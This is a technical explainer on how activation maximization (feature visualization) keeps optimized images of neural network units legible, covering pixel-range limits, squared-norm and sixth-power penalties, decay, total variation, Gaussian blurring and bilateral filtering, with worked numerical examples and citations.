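# Regularization and random transformations in activation maximization: how optimized images of neural network units are made legible

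## The task and why the image must be constrained

Activation maximization, also called feature visualization, is a technique for finding what a part of a neural network responds to. It starts from an arbitrary image, usually random noise, and changes the pixels step by step until the chosen part responds as strongly as possible. Researchers use it mainly on networks that classify photographs. With no constraint on the image, it mostly produces noise, so nearly every working version keeps the image legible with a limit on pixel values, a preference for smoothness, a blur, or small random shifts and rotations during the search.

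### Units, channels and class scores

A vision network passes the pixel values of an image through a series of layers to produce a list of numbers. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) uses a typical one, nearly identical to AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012. The network takes a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels. Its first five layers are convolutional: each slides a set of small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter matches at each position. The fifth layer has 256 filters and produces a 13 × 13 grid of numbers for each. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and each grid is a channel, made up of all the neurons that apply the same filter at different positions. Channel 151 of that layer responds to human and animal faces, although the network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled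 photographs that has no category for faces. The last layer gives a thousand class scores, one per ImageNet category, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one.

A unit is the neuron, channel or class output that an investigator wants to visualize. Let a(x) be the unit's activation when the input is the image x. For a class, a(x) can be either the score or the probability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better-looking images from the score. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes, which adds nothing of the wanted class to the image, but they say the probability may simply be harder to optimize.

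Researchers also search collections of photographs for those that excite a unit most. This is a useful check, but a photograph contains many things at once. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. An image synthesized from scratch should contain only what raises the activation.

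The building is done by gradient ascent. The gradient ∂a/∂x lists, for every pixel and colour, how much the activation would change if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. Training uses such gradients to adjust the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image moves:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

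where η is the step size. The loop runs for a set number of steps or until the activation passes some threshold. For the network just described it adjusts 154,587 numbers at once, and nothing in the rule favours images that look like anything.

### The 2009 method

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the name "activation maximization" in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They believed the technique was new, although later authors also credit Berkes and Wiskott (2005) with searching numerically for optimal stimuli. In 2009, researchers could inspect a network's first layer by plotting its weights as small images, but they had no comparably simple way to inspect the higher layers.

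Some constraint was necessary from the start. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x plus a constant, so if w·x is positive, doubling the contrast of the image doubles that sum, and there is no maximum to find. Erhan and colleagues therefore fixed the image's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and looked for

x* = arg max a(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

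For a first-layer unit, the solution is x* = ρw/‖w‖, which is the unit's own filter at a different contrast. The method therefore agrees with the older practice of displaying filters as images, which worked only in the first layer, and the same definition applies to deeper layers.

Their networks were small by later standards and learned without labels. They used deep belief networks, which model the distribution of their inputs, and stacks of denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore corrupted inputs. They trained them on 2.5 million images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each, made by distorting the standard MNIST set, and on 100,000 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from natural photographs. To visualize a unit in the second or third layer, they started with an image whose pixels were drawn at random between 0 and 1. They then repeatedly took a step along the gradient and rescaled the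 whole image to the average norm of the training images, until the activation stopped rising by much. They did not force individual pixels to stay between 0 and 1, which had made the results worse when they tried it on the digits.

Erhan and colleagues ran each search from 9 random starts, and most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern, with similar final activations. This surprised them, because a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of its input, and one would expect different starting images to lead to different local maxima. Either they had been consistently lucky or these units had something close to a single peak. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that it mainly produced strong responses in the unit it was made for. Some third-layer patterns from the digit networks looked like pseudo-digits. On the natural patches, they found gratings and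 corners.

Then they enlarged the patches to 20 × 20 pixels, and the searches no longer converged to a single solution. They attributed this to the more complex distribution of larger patches, and suggested that digits and 12 × 12 patches may have worked only because both are simple. They did not test this, but the image sizes give it some support. A digit image has 784 pixels and a 20 × 20 patch has only 400, so the number of pixels alone cannot explain the failure. The networks also differed, however, so there may be other causes. They hoped that convolutional networks would restore good visualizations on large inputs.

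Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, soon used a fixed norm on far larger images. They trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled frames of 200 × 200 pixels from YouTube videos. Its best face-detecting neuron was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". They took the neuron's optimized image as confirmation that it had learned the concept of a face. A large input therefore does not by itself make the method fail. However, this was one neuron, chosen because it was the best face detector in the network, and the people interpreting its image knew what to look for.

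### What large networks produce without constraints

Maximizing activation alone did not reliably produce recognizable images for convolutional classifiers of ordinary photographs, despite hopes in 2009 that it would. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient of one class probability until it reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognizable. Adding a regularizer, which is any device that builds an assumption about plausible images into the search, made them easier to recognize and slightly lowered the network's confidence.

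Yosinski and colleagues report that such images typically contain extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs with no overall arrangement. Carefully tuning the step size does not remove the noise, according to Olah and colleagues. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects tends to appear, but the noise dominates it. Newer networks have similar problems. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) describes high-frequency artifacts and a lack of consistent global structure, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) deals with high-frequency noise when visualizing features inside diffusion models, a kind of image generator.

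"High frequency" here refers to space. Spatial frequency is how fast brightness or colour changes across an image. Take two rows of eight pixels, with 1 for white and 0 for black:

1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0

1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0

The first pattern goes through one cycle of light and dark in eight pixels, and the second goes through four, the most that eight pixels can hold. Both have four white pixels and the same average brightness and norm, so the 2009 constraint, a fixed norm, does not favor either one.

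Neighbouring values differ once in the first row and seven times in the second. Unconstrained images are full of high-frequency patterns like the second. Real photographs also contain some high frequencies, because sharp edges need them, so a constraint that removes the noise can also blur the edges.

Part of the noise comes from how networks shrink their grids, either by moving filters more than one pixel at a time (strided convolution) or by merging small blocks of numbers (pooling). Olah and colleagues observed that both put checkerboard patterns into the gradient. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found that the gradient's high-frequency content rises sharply at each max-pooling step, even in an untrained network. The patterns also seem closely related to adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. Engstrom, Tsipras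 and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained networks to resist such alterations and obtained recognizable images from them with no regularizer. Ordinary networks of the same design gave mostly meaningless images, so the architecture cannot be the whole cause.

### The objective and its reading as a prior

The usual remedy changes the problem to

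maximize a(x) − λR(x).

R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less plausible by some chosen standard, and λ sets how heavily that penalty counts against activation. When λ = 0, the search is unconstrained.

The formula has a probabilistic reading, which Nguyen and colleagues set out in their 2019 survey. Let y stand for the class of interest. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given the class is proportional to p(y|x)p(x): the probability that the classifier assigns to the class, times the probability of meeting such an image at all. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the most probable image maximizes

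log p(y|x) + log p(x).

The activation corresponds to the first term and −λR(x) to the second, up to a constant. Choosing a penalty therefore means choosing a prior, p(x) proportional to e^(−λR(x)). If R counts the changes between neighbours in the two rows above and λ is 1, the first row is e⁶ (about 400) times as probable as the second. A penalty on the squared norm corresponds to a Gaussian prior. With no penalty, the prior is uniform, so static is as probable as a photograph of a dog.

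This also suggests why the classifier cannot supply the missing term, p(x). It learns p(y|x), which divides the space of images into classes, and the region it assigns to a class may be much larger than the part where the training images lie. Nguyen and colleagues gave this as their leading hypothesis in 2014 for why their optimized images were unrecognizable. A search could then go deep into the region for "bell pepper" and end up far from every picture of one. Information about p(x) has to come from another source, either a simple rule about smoothness or a generator trained on real images.

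The correspondence is exact only if a(x) is the logarithm of the softmax probability. The raw class score leaves out the other classes, and an image made to maximize the score for "hartebeest" is likely to also excite "impala" strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. For a hidden neuron, the correspondence also requires treating the units of its layer as if they were competing categories. Interpreting a penalty as a prior is useful for understanding what the penalty assumes, but less reliable for understanding what the finished image means.

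### Where a constraint can enter

A penalty enters through the objective, and its gradient joins that of the activation:

x ← x + η(∂a/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x).

The alternating row has seven changes, so its penalty is seven times that of the other row under a measure such as total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels. R must have a usable gradient for this to work.

A regularization operator acts on the image directly after each step:

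x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x).

For example, r might be a slight blur that averages each pixel with its neighbour. This turns the alternating row into uniform grey but leaves most of the first row unchanged. Yosinski and colleagues preferred this form because it is more general, since r need not be the gradient of any penalty. One of their operators sets faint pixels to zero, so that parts of the image not needed to activate the unit stay blank. The rescaling that Erhan and colleagues performed after every step is also an operator.

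A random transformation T, such as a small shift, can come between the image and the network:

x ← x + η ∂a(T(x))/∂x, with a new T at each step.

Over many steps, the search increases the unit's average activation across all the transformations. A shift of one pixel swaps light and dark throughout the alternating row but changes the other row only at its edges, so patterns that depend on exact alignment produce a lower average activation. The 2019 survey classes random transformation as a hand-designed prior. Strictly, the transformation changes the activation term, and how much it suppresses a pattern depends on the unit.

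The last possibility is to change the gradient before using it, for example by dividing each of its frequency components by its frequency. A pattern of four cycles then grows a quarter as fast as a pattern of one cycle with an equally strong gradient. This is known as preconditioning in optimization theory. It doesn't move the maxima of a(x), but it changes which of them the search reaches and how fast. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes its advantage as resisting high frequencies while still letting them build up where the gradient consistently favours them. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether to call it a regularizer. In the probabilistic reading it adds nothing to log p(x), but it still seemed to reduce the noise when every other regularizer was switched off.

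Current work combines these techniques. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes features found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. It maximizes a feature's activation minus squared-norm and total-variation penalties, and applies random transformations at every step. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* combines a total-variation penalty, random transformations and a filtered gradient.

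## Keeping pixel values within bounds

Increasing an image's contrast increases a first-layer unit's activation, which is why the 2009 method fixed the norm of the image. Deeper units behave in much the same way. Most vision classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLU), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In a ReLU network without biases (added constants), doubling every pixel value doubles every activation. Real networks have biases, so the doubling is only approximate.

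Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any image, including static, by a large enough factor makes a ReLU network assign one class a probability close to 1. The network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As the factor grows, the image eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on every class score changes at a constant rate. The probability of the class whose score rises fastest therefore approaches 1. The proof requires pixel values that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that images normally lie between 0 and 1. Limiting pixel values thus removes the easiest way to raise an activation, although unrecognizable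 images within the limit can still score highly.

Some networks, such as AlexNet, contain normalization layers, which divide activations by the size of neighbouring ones. Rescaling the image then leaves the output unchanged, so the objective does not determine the contrast. For this reason, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, wanted to bound pixel values in these networks. They considered the bound even more important in networks without such layers, where a larger pixel range directly produces larger activations.

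The right bounds depend on the network. Some networks take pixel values from 0 to 1, others from −1 to 1, from 0 to 255 or from −117 to 138. According to Lucid's *Failure Modes*, a troubleshooting page for a feature visualization library, a wrong range is the most common reason visualizations of a new model fail. If a search keeps its image between 0 and 1 but the network takes values from 0 to 255, the input is almost uniformly black. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, noted that the biases in the first few layers suit a "natural" working range, so contrast matters in those layers even when later layers are insensitive to it.

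### The squared-norm penalty

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, replaced the fixed norm with a penalty. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply activation maximization to convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet. Their network had eight layers of weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs in a thousand classes. For a class c with score S_c(I), they looked for an image I that maximizes

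S_c(I) − λ‖I‖².

The network took zero-centred images as input, so an image of zeros represented the mean training image. The optimization started from zeros and followed the gradient, and the mean image was then added to the result.

They maximized the class score rather than the softmax probability so that the other classes would not affect the search. When they tried the probability, the results were "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation that the score was the better choice. This is weak evidence, because another drawback of the probability could also explain the poor results. Its gradient, given in a survey by Nguyen and colleagues, contains the probability itself as a factor. If the network has no preference among a thousand classes, that factor is 0.001, and the search barely moves. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the factor, and Nguyen and colleagues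 report that this version works well even though the other classes still affect the search.

Researchers judged the quality of these images by eye. Simonyan and colleagues considered their images understandable, and pointed out that a single image captured different aspects of a class's appearance, but Yosinski and colleagues later called the images "slightly discernible". In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) listed unnatural colours and repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies, among the faults of this and later methods. They also saw the mixture of aspects as a fault, since parts of the image may be developing towards different kinds of example, such as a red pepper and a green one.

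### What the penalty does to a linear unit

The linear case shows how little a squared-norm penalty asks of an image. Let a(x) = w·x. The gradient of w·x − λ‖x‖² is w − 2λx, which is zero at

x = w/(2λ).

The solution w/(2λ) equals the fixed-norm solution, ρw/‖w‖, when λ = ‖w‖/(2ρ), so the result is again the unit's own filter at some contrast. If w is the sum of a broad pattern s and pixel-to-pixel noise n, the solution is s/(2λ) + n/(2λ). A larger λ makes the whole image fainter but doesn't reduce the noise relative to the pattern.

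The Gaussian prior behind the penalty has the same limitation. Since e^(−λ‖x‖²) is a product with one factor for each pixel value, the prior treats all pixel values as independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1/(2λ). An image drawn at random from this prior is white noise, whereas photographs have more energy at low spatial frequencies than at high ones.

The L2 (squared-norm) penalty does not itself favour smoothness, although the survey by Nguyen and colleagues presents it as a way to avoid uninterpretable high-frequency images. For a linear unit, it cannot prevent them. In a deep network, it may have some indirect effect, because lower contrast leaves some hidden units switched off and so changes the gradient. *SALVE* accordingly relies on its total-variation penalty to reduce noise.

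### Decay after each step

Yosinski and colleagues applied the same idea as an operator. After each gradient step, they multiplied the whole image by 1 − θ, where θ is a small number:

x ← (1 − θ)(x + ηg)

with g for the gradient ∂a/∂x. If g stays constant, the image stops changing when the decay removes exactly what the step adds, which happens at

x = (1 − θ)ηg/θ.

Two of the decay values Yosinski and colleagues settled on, θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.0001, have very different effects. With θ = 0.3, the image settles at 2.33ηg, so it never holds more than about two steps' worth of change, and it gets halfway there in two steps. With θ = 0.0001, it settles at 9,999ηg and needs about 6,900 steps to get halfway. In a run of 300 steps it would reach 296ηg, compared with 300ηg without decay, so the decay barely limits it.

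Decay also fades the starting image, leaving a share (1 − θ)^t of it after t steps. With θ = 0.3, less than 3% remains after ten steps, but with θ = 0.0001, 97% remains after 300. With decay this weak, a search that starts from random noise can leave some of that noise in the final picture. Simonyan and colleagues avoided this by starting from an image of zeros.

Yosinski and colleagues' published images of the "gorilla" class are consistent with the linear analysis. The setting with θ = 0.3 had no blur, and they describe its images as showing high-frequency patterns. The setting with θ = 0.0001 included a blur every four steps and tended to produce lower frequencies. They preferred this setting, and the blur probably affected its images far more than the decay did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effects of blur and decay, because the first setting also zeroed the faintest 20% of pixels.

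For plain gradient ascent, decay and penalty are nearly the same thing. Writing out the step for the penalized objective gives

x ← x + η(g − 2λx) = (1 − 2ηλ)x + ηg,

which is decay with θ = 2ηλ, except that it does not shrink the newest step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) contains a proof of this equivalence for the training of network weights. It also explains why the equivalence fails for Adam, a popular optimizer that scales each gradient by the size of earlier ones. Adam scales the pull of the penalty too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they would under decay. The same algebra applies to pixels. With Adam, an L2 penalty is weakest on the pixels that the gradient pushes hardest, and those are the ones most likely to become extreme.

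### A limit on the range

Yosinski and colleagues used decay to prevent a few extreme pixel values from dominating the image. For a linear unit, though, decay shrinks all pixels in proportion. If one pixel has 32 times the weight of another, its value ends up 32 times as large, whatever the decay strength θ.

A steeper penalty does change the balance. In 2014 Mahendran and Vedaldi penalized the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values. For a linear unit, the best value of pixel i then satisfies

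|xᵢ| = (|wᵢ|/(6λ))^(1/5),

so a pixel with 32 times the weight ends up only twice as strong. They developed this penalty for reconstructing images from a network's activations. In 2016 they revised it and used it for activation maximization as well:

N(x) = (1/HW) Σ (‖x_p‖/B)⁶

Here H and W are the height and width of the image, and the sum runs over its pixels. ‖x_p‖ is the length of pixel p's colour vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared red, green and blue values after the mean is subtracted. B is the typical length, set to 80. If every pixel has the typical length, N = 1. A pixel of twice that length adds 64 times as much to N as a typical one, and a pixel of half the length adds 1/64 as much. With a squared penalty, the factors would be 4 and 1/4. The sixth power therefore penalizes ordinary pixels only lightly and extreme ones heavily.

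The revision also changed how the penalty treats colour. The 2014 version took the sixth power of each colour value separately, so a pixel that differs from the mean only in red receives nine times the penalty of a pixel that differs equally in red, green and blue and whose colour vector has the same length. Mahendran and Vedaldi thought this might slightly bias the colours. The revised version uses the length of the colour vector, which removes the difference.

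They added a hard limit of 2B, or 160. The penalty is infinite beyond it, and after each step the algorithm moves any value outside the allowed range back to the boundary. They observed that with the hard limit but without the sixth-power term, pixels tended to saturate at the limit. The linear case suggests why. Inside the limit there is no penalty for moving, so every pixel continues in the direction of its gradient until it reaches the boundary. A pixel with a tiny weight gets there too, only more slowly than one with a large weight. The finished image then shows the direction in which each pixel would raise the activation, but no longer shows which pixels matter to the unit.

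Another solution is to make values outside the range impossible. Lucent, an open-source library for feature visualization, can pass an unrestricted image z through the sigmoid function, x = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The search adjusts z and needs no penalty or correction after each step, but pixels can still saturate. With a constant gradient, z keeps moving in the same direction and x keeps approaching 0 or 1. The approach slows because the sigmoid's slope, x(1 − x), falls from 0.25 in the middle of the range to about 0.01 at x = 0.99.

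Neuroscientists combine a fixed norm with a hard limit on pixel values when they apply activation maximization to models of real neurons. In *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, the researchers searched for short videos that excite models of retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. After each step, they rescaled the video to a norm of 30. They also clipped each colour channel to its range in the film used to train the model.

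Limits of this kind do not produce natural colours. A range penalty applies to each pixel separately and ignores which colours usually occur together. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues found that range penalties were effective against extreme colour values but did not make the overall colour distribution more realistic. They got better colours by starting the optimization from the average of 15 similar training photographs.

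### Removing faint pixels

All these limits act on strong pixels, but faint ones can also clutter the image. Almost every pixel affects the unit slightly, so the gradient changes almost all of them, and a weak pattern builds up across the image. The sixth-power penalty can make this pattern more visible. For a linear unit, a pixel with 1/32 of another's weight ends up half as strong.

Yosinski and colleagues used two operators to set unneeded pixels to zero. One targets faint pixels. It computes the length of each pixel's colour vector and zeroes the pixels whose vectors are shorter than a chosen percentile. A percentile of 50 zeroes half the pixels each time the operator is applied.

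The other operator removes pixels that contribute little to the activation, even if they are bright. A pixel's contribution is the change in activation when that pixel becomes zero:

|a(x) − a(x with pixel p set to zero)|.

Measuring it directly takes one pass through the network per pixel, or 51,529 passes for a 227 × 227 image. Yosinski and colleagues therefore treated the unit as linear near the current image. Under that approximation, setting a pixel to zero changes the activation by its value times its gradient, summed over the three colours:

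|Σ x_pc ∂a/∂x_pc|, with the sum over colours c.

A single backward pass gives the gradient for all pixels. Because the operator uses the absolute value, it keeps pixels with a large effect in either direction. It does not blank pixels that strongly lower the activation, because gradient ascent already corrects them and blanking them would require large jumps, for which the linear approximation is unreliable.

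For a linear unit with an L2 penalty, the two operators remove the same pixels, because each pixel's contribution is proportional to its squared length. In a deep network they can differ, and the gradient-based estimate of a pixel's contribution can be badly wrong. For example, if a unit outputs the larger of two pixel values, 10 and 9.9, the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second, so the estimated contributions are 10 and 0. But removing the first pixel lowers the output by only 0.1, because the unit then outputs 9.9.

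Yosinski and colleagues also varied the strength of each regularizer separately. Too much decay made the optimization fail. At θ = 0.9, for example, the image would settle at 0.11ηg under a constant gradient, which may be too faint to activate the hidden units that the target depends on. Too much clipping of either kind made the images harder to interpret. A percentile threshold blanks the same share of pixels however much they matter, and a blanked pixel is blanked again unless a single gradient step lifts it above the threshold. Parts of an object that would have emerged gradually may never appear, so an empty background in such an image is poor evidence that the unit ignores backgrounds.

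## Smoothing the image: total variation, blurring and bilateral filters

Shuffling a photograph's pixels into static would not change its squared-norm or sixth-power penalty. A smoothness constraint acts on neighbouring pixels together, either by penalizing the differences between them or by averaging them with a filter after each gradient step.

### Total variation and its exponent

For each pixel p, let h be the difference between p and the pixel to its right, and v the difference between p and the pixel below. Mahendran and Vedaldi penalized

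R(x) = Σ (h² + v²)^(β/2),

where the sum runs over all pixels and the three colours. They also divided by constants that bring the penalty of a reasonable image to about 1. With β = 1, this is total variation (TV) in the strict sense. With β = 2, their default, it is a sum of squared differences. In 2016 they added a footnote that "TV norm", their 2014 name for this version, was not really correct. The looser usage survives: in *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, "total variation" means the sum of squared differences between neighbours, including diagonal ones.

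The exponent β determines how heavily the penalty weighs sharp edges relative to gradual changes. Suppose brightness rises by 1 along a row of pixels. If it rises in a single step, the penalty is 1 for any β. If it rises in ten equal steps, the penalty is 10 × 0.1^β, which is 1 for β = 1, about 0.32 for β = 1.5 and 0.1 for β = 2. The sharp edge therefore has the same penalty as the gradual rise when β = 1, and ten times the penalty when β = 2.

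The exponent also affects faint ripples. With β = 1, the penalty pulls two neighbouring pixels together equally hard whether they differ by 0.01, as in a ripple, or by 1, as at an edge, so small ripples vanish and flat patches remain. With β = 2, the pull is proportional to the difference, so it is a hundred times weaker on the ripple than on the edge.

Despite the apparent advantages of β = 1, Mahendran and Vedaldi got unwanted "spikes" with it when they reconstructed a photograph of a spoonbill from a convolutional network's activations. These were isolated points that stood out sharply from their surroundings. The same fault was already known from using TV to fill in images between sample points. Along a line, the TV penalty depends only on the total change in brightness, but in two dimensions it also depends on the length of the boundary around which the change happens, so a bright point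 adds the least penalty when its boundary is very short.

A cone of brightness with height 1 and radius R shows the effect. Its slope is 1/R over an area of πR², so its penalty is about πR^(2−β). With β = 1, the penalty is πR, and halving the radius halves it. With β = 2, the penalty is π at any radius, so narrowing the cone doesn't reduce it. With β = 1.5, narrowing the cone still reduces the penalty somewhat, but the spikes had already disappeared from the spoonbill at that value. The reconstructions were blurrier at 1.5 and 2 than at 1, which Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted to get rid of the spikes.

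They also considered exponents below 1, which better fit the differences between neighbouring pixels in real photographs. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 3.2 for the ten-step ramp and still 1 for the abrupt edge. This penalty favours sharp edges but makes the spikes worse, so matching one statistic of photographs more closely does not guarantee a better picture.

### The penalty at different frequencies

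With β = 2, the penalty has a simple form in terms of spatial frequency. Take a wave with f cycles per pixel. Subtracting each pixel from its neighbour multiplies the wave's amplitude by 2 sin(πf), so the penalty on its power is proportional to

4 sin²(πf) ≈ (2πf)² for waves many pixels long.

Doubling the frequency of a broad wave roughly quadruples its penalty, but the penalty rises more slowly near the highest frequency the pixels can represent. A pattern that repeats every 2 pixels is penalized 26 times as much as one of equal contrast that repeats every 16 pixels. If the penalty grew exactly with the square of the frequency, the ratio would be 64.

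Under the prior e^(−λR), the frequencies are then independent, and power falls as about 1/f². Power falls at roughly the same rate in natural images, because their amplitude falls as about 1/f and power is amplitude squared.

The match covers only the strength of each frequency. A sharp edge needs waves of many frequencies to line up at one place, but the penalty doesn't depend on how they line up, so an image drawn at random from this prior looks like clouds. Brightening the whole image uniformly also doesn't increase the penalty, so the search still needs a limit on pixel values.

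For a linear unit, the squared norm leaves the noise in the unit's filter intact, while the β = 2 penalty divides each frequency component of the filter by 4 sin²(πf), apart from a common factor. If the filter contains a 16-pixel pattern and 2-pixel noise of equal strength, the pattern ends up 26 times stronger than the noise. The weight λ again changes only the contrast.

Yosinski and colleagues offer what they call a tentative explanation for why gradients need such a correction. They measured the average activations of edge filters in the first layer of four separately trained networks on ImageNet's validation photographs. The five filters with the lowest frequencies averaged 90, and the five with the highest averaged 5.4, a 17-fold difference that they attribute to the spectrum of natural images. A second-layer unit may therefore need stronger connections to the high-frequency filters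 to use both kinds of information. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same connection weights, so fine patterns would grow faster than broad ones. If so, a penalty that rises with frequency partly cancels an imbalance that the network learned from photographs. The explanation assumes that a filter's average activation represents its whole range of activations.

### Blurring after each step

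Yosinski and colleagues smoothed the image with a Gaussian blur, an operator that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weight at distance d is proportional to e^(−d²/(2σ²)), where σ is the width of the blur. The blur multiplies a wave of frequency f by

m = e^(−2π²σ²f²).

A blur one pixel wide keeps 0.7% of a 2-pixel pattern, 29% of a 4-pixel pattern and 93% of a 16-pixel pattern. A single blur therefore removes pixel noise and only slightly weakens larger shapes, but the losses accumulate. Ten blurs leave only 46% of the 16-pixel pattern unless gradient steps restore it between blurs.

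Since the exponents add, n blurs of width σ equal one blur of width σ√n. Ten blurs of width 1 pixel, for example, equal one of about 3.2 pixels. Blurring took the most computation of Yosinski and colleagues' operators, so they used this rule to save time. Three of their four chosen settings blur the image only every fourth step. Their preferred setting, a 1-pixel blur every fourth step, is close to a half-pixel blur after every step. The match is approximate because the image changes between blurs.

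Blurring is a form of decay in which θ depends on frequency. For a one-pixel blur, θ is 0.993 for the 2-pixel pattern and 0.074 for the 16-pixel pattern. If the gradient stays constant and the blur follows every step, each pattern settles at m/(1 − m) times what one step adds, where m = 1 − θ is the fraction of the pattern that remains after each blur. For broad patterns this is close to 1/(2π²σ²f²), the same 1/f² rule as for the β = 2 penalty. *Feature Visualization* accordingly describes blurring as a squared penalty on each frequency component, scaled by frequency. But the blur suppresses pixel-scale patterns much more than the penalty does. The 16-pixel pattern settles at about 1,700 times the strength of the 2-pixel pattern, compared with 26 times under the penalty.

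That figure holds for an image saved right after a blur. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, write the update with the blur first:

x ← r(x) + η ∂a/∂x.

The newest step then remains unblurred, and the same calculation gives a ratio of about 13. The two loops alternate almost the same operations and differ mainly in which comes last. A run that blurs only every few steps should therefore end with a blur, or the finished picture will contain several steps' worth of unblurred noise.

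### What smoothing removes

Neither a blur nor a β = 2 penalty distinguishes noise from real detail at the same frequency. A one-pixel blur turns an abrupt edge into a ramp about 2.6 pixels wide, measured from 10% to 90% of the rise, and ten blurs widen it to about 8 pixels. The gradient can sharpen the edge again between blurs, but only if the unit responds strongly enough to sharpness. Fine texture loses more, since each blur removes 71% of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels. Heavy smoothing can therefore remove the fine fur or narrow grid that a unit detects.

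In *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), Øygard visualized units in the fifth and last convolutional layer of VGG-S, blurring the image between gradient steps. One unit appeared to detect collars, and its image showed a flesh-coloured blob above the collar in place of a face. Øygard thought that the network might not have learned the details of faces, but also that the blob might be an artifact of the visualization. Blurring weakens small details such as eyes and mouths first, so the image alone cannot show which explanation is correct. Repeating the search with a narrower blur would be a better test. If the face stayed blank while other small details sharpened, the blur would be a less likely explanation.

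Some of the VGG-S pictures were hard to interpret until Øygard looked at the photographs that activated the same units most strongly. One unit responded to grids, and others to out-of-focus backgrounds. A smooth picture would be correct for the background units, but the smoothness constraint alone could have produced something similar.

### Filters that keep edges

A bilateral filter averages neighbouring pixels but gives little weight to those with very different values. The weight of a neighbour is proportional to

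e^(−d²/(2σ²)) × e^(−Δ²/(2τ²)),

where d is its distance, Δ is the difference in value, and τ sets how large a difference counts as an edge. With τ = 0.1, a neighbour that differs by 0.05 keeps 88% of its usual weight, and one that differs by 1 has practically none. The filter therefore evens out faint noise on either side of a strong edge without mixing the two sides.

The bilateral filter also preserves strong noise. In a row that alternates between 0 and 1, every pixel differs from its immediate neighbours as much as it would across an edge, so the filter leaves the row almost unchanged. The filter therefore has to remove noise while it is still faint, which is feasible in activation maximization because each gradient step adds only a little.

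Tyka (2016), in *Class visualization with bilateral filters*, used this filter to visualize classes of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier deeper than AlexNet. The published examples include a tarantula, a pelican and an artichoke. Tyka made them partly for an art show and did not compare them with Gaussian-blurred versions of the same classes, so they show that the filter works but not how much it improves on blurring. Olah and colleagues say the filter can improve slightly on plain blurring.

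Nguyen and colleagues took a different approach in 2016 because they found that Gaussian blur made images too soft. After each gradient step, they looked for an image z that stays close to the current image x but has a lower total variation:

minimize TV(z) + (λ/2)‖z − x‖².

The next gradient step starts from the result, z. A larger λ keeps z closer to x and gives a sharper image. They solved this inner problem with split Bregman, an algorithm for minimizing functions that have no derivative at some points. TV with β = 1 is such a function because the absolute value of a difference has a corner at zero. They ran 100 inner iterations per gradient ascent step. These iterations don't require passes through the network, so they take less computation than the same number of ascent steps.

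A small example shows why the minimization removes noise but keeps edges. Let λ = 20, and take a row with two flat halves of 50 pixels each, one at 0 and the other at 1. The minimization moves each half by 0.001 towards the other, so the edge stays abrupt and keeps 99.8% of its height. Now take a row that alternates between 0.1 above and 0.1 below its mean. Two neighbours pull each interior pixel towards the mean, and the pixel has no flat region to share the pull with, so the row becomes flat.

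Nguyen and colleagues found this procedure more flexible than a penalty in the objective, and its results slightly better than those of Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. The separate minimization may not explain the better results, because with a fixed step size η, the loop stops changing at the same images as ordinary ascent on a(x) − TV(x)/(ηλ), so in principle it solves the same kind of problem. The methods also differ in the exponent. Mahendran and Vedaldi used β = 2 by default, which blurs edges.

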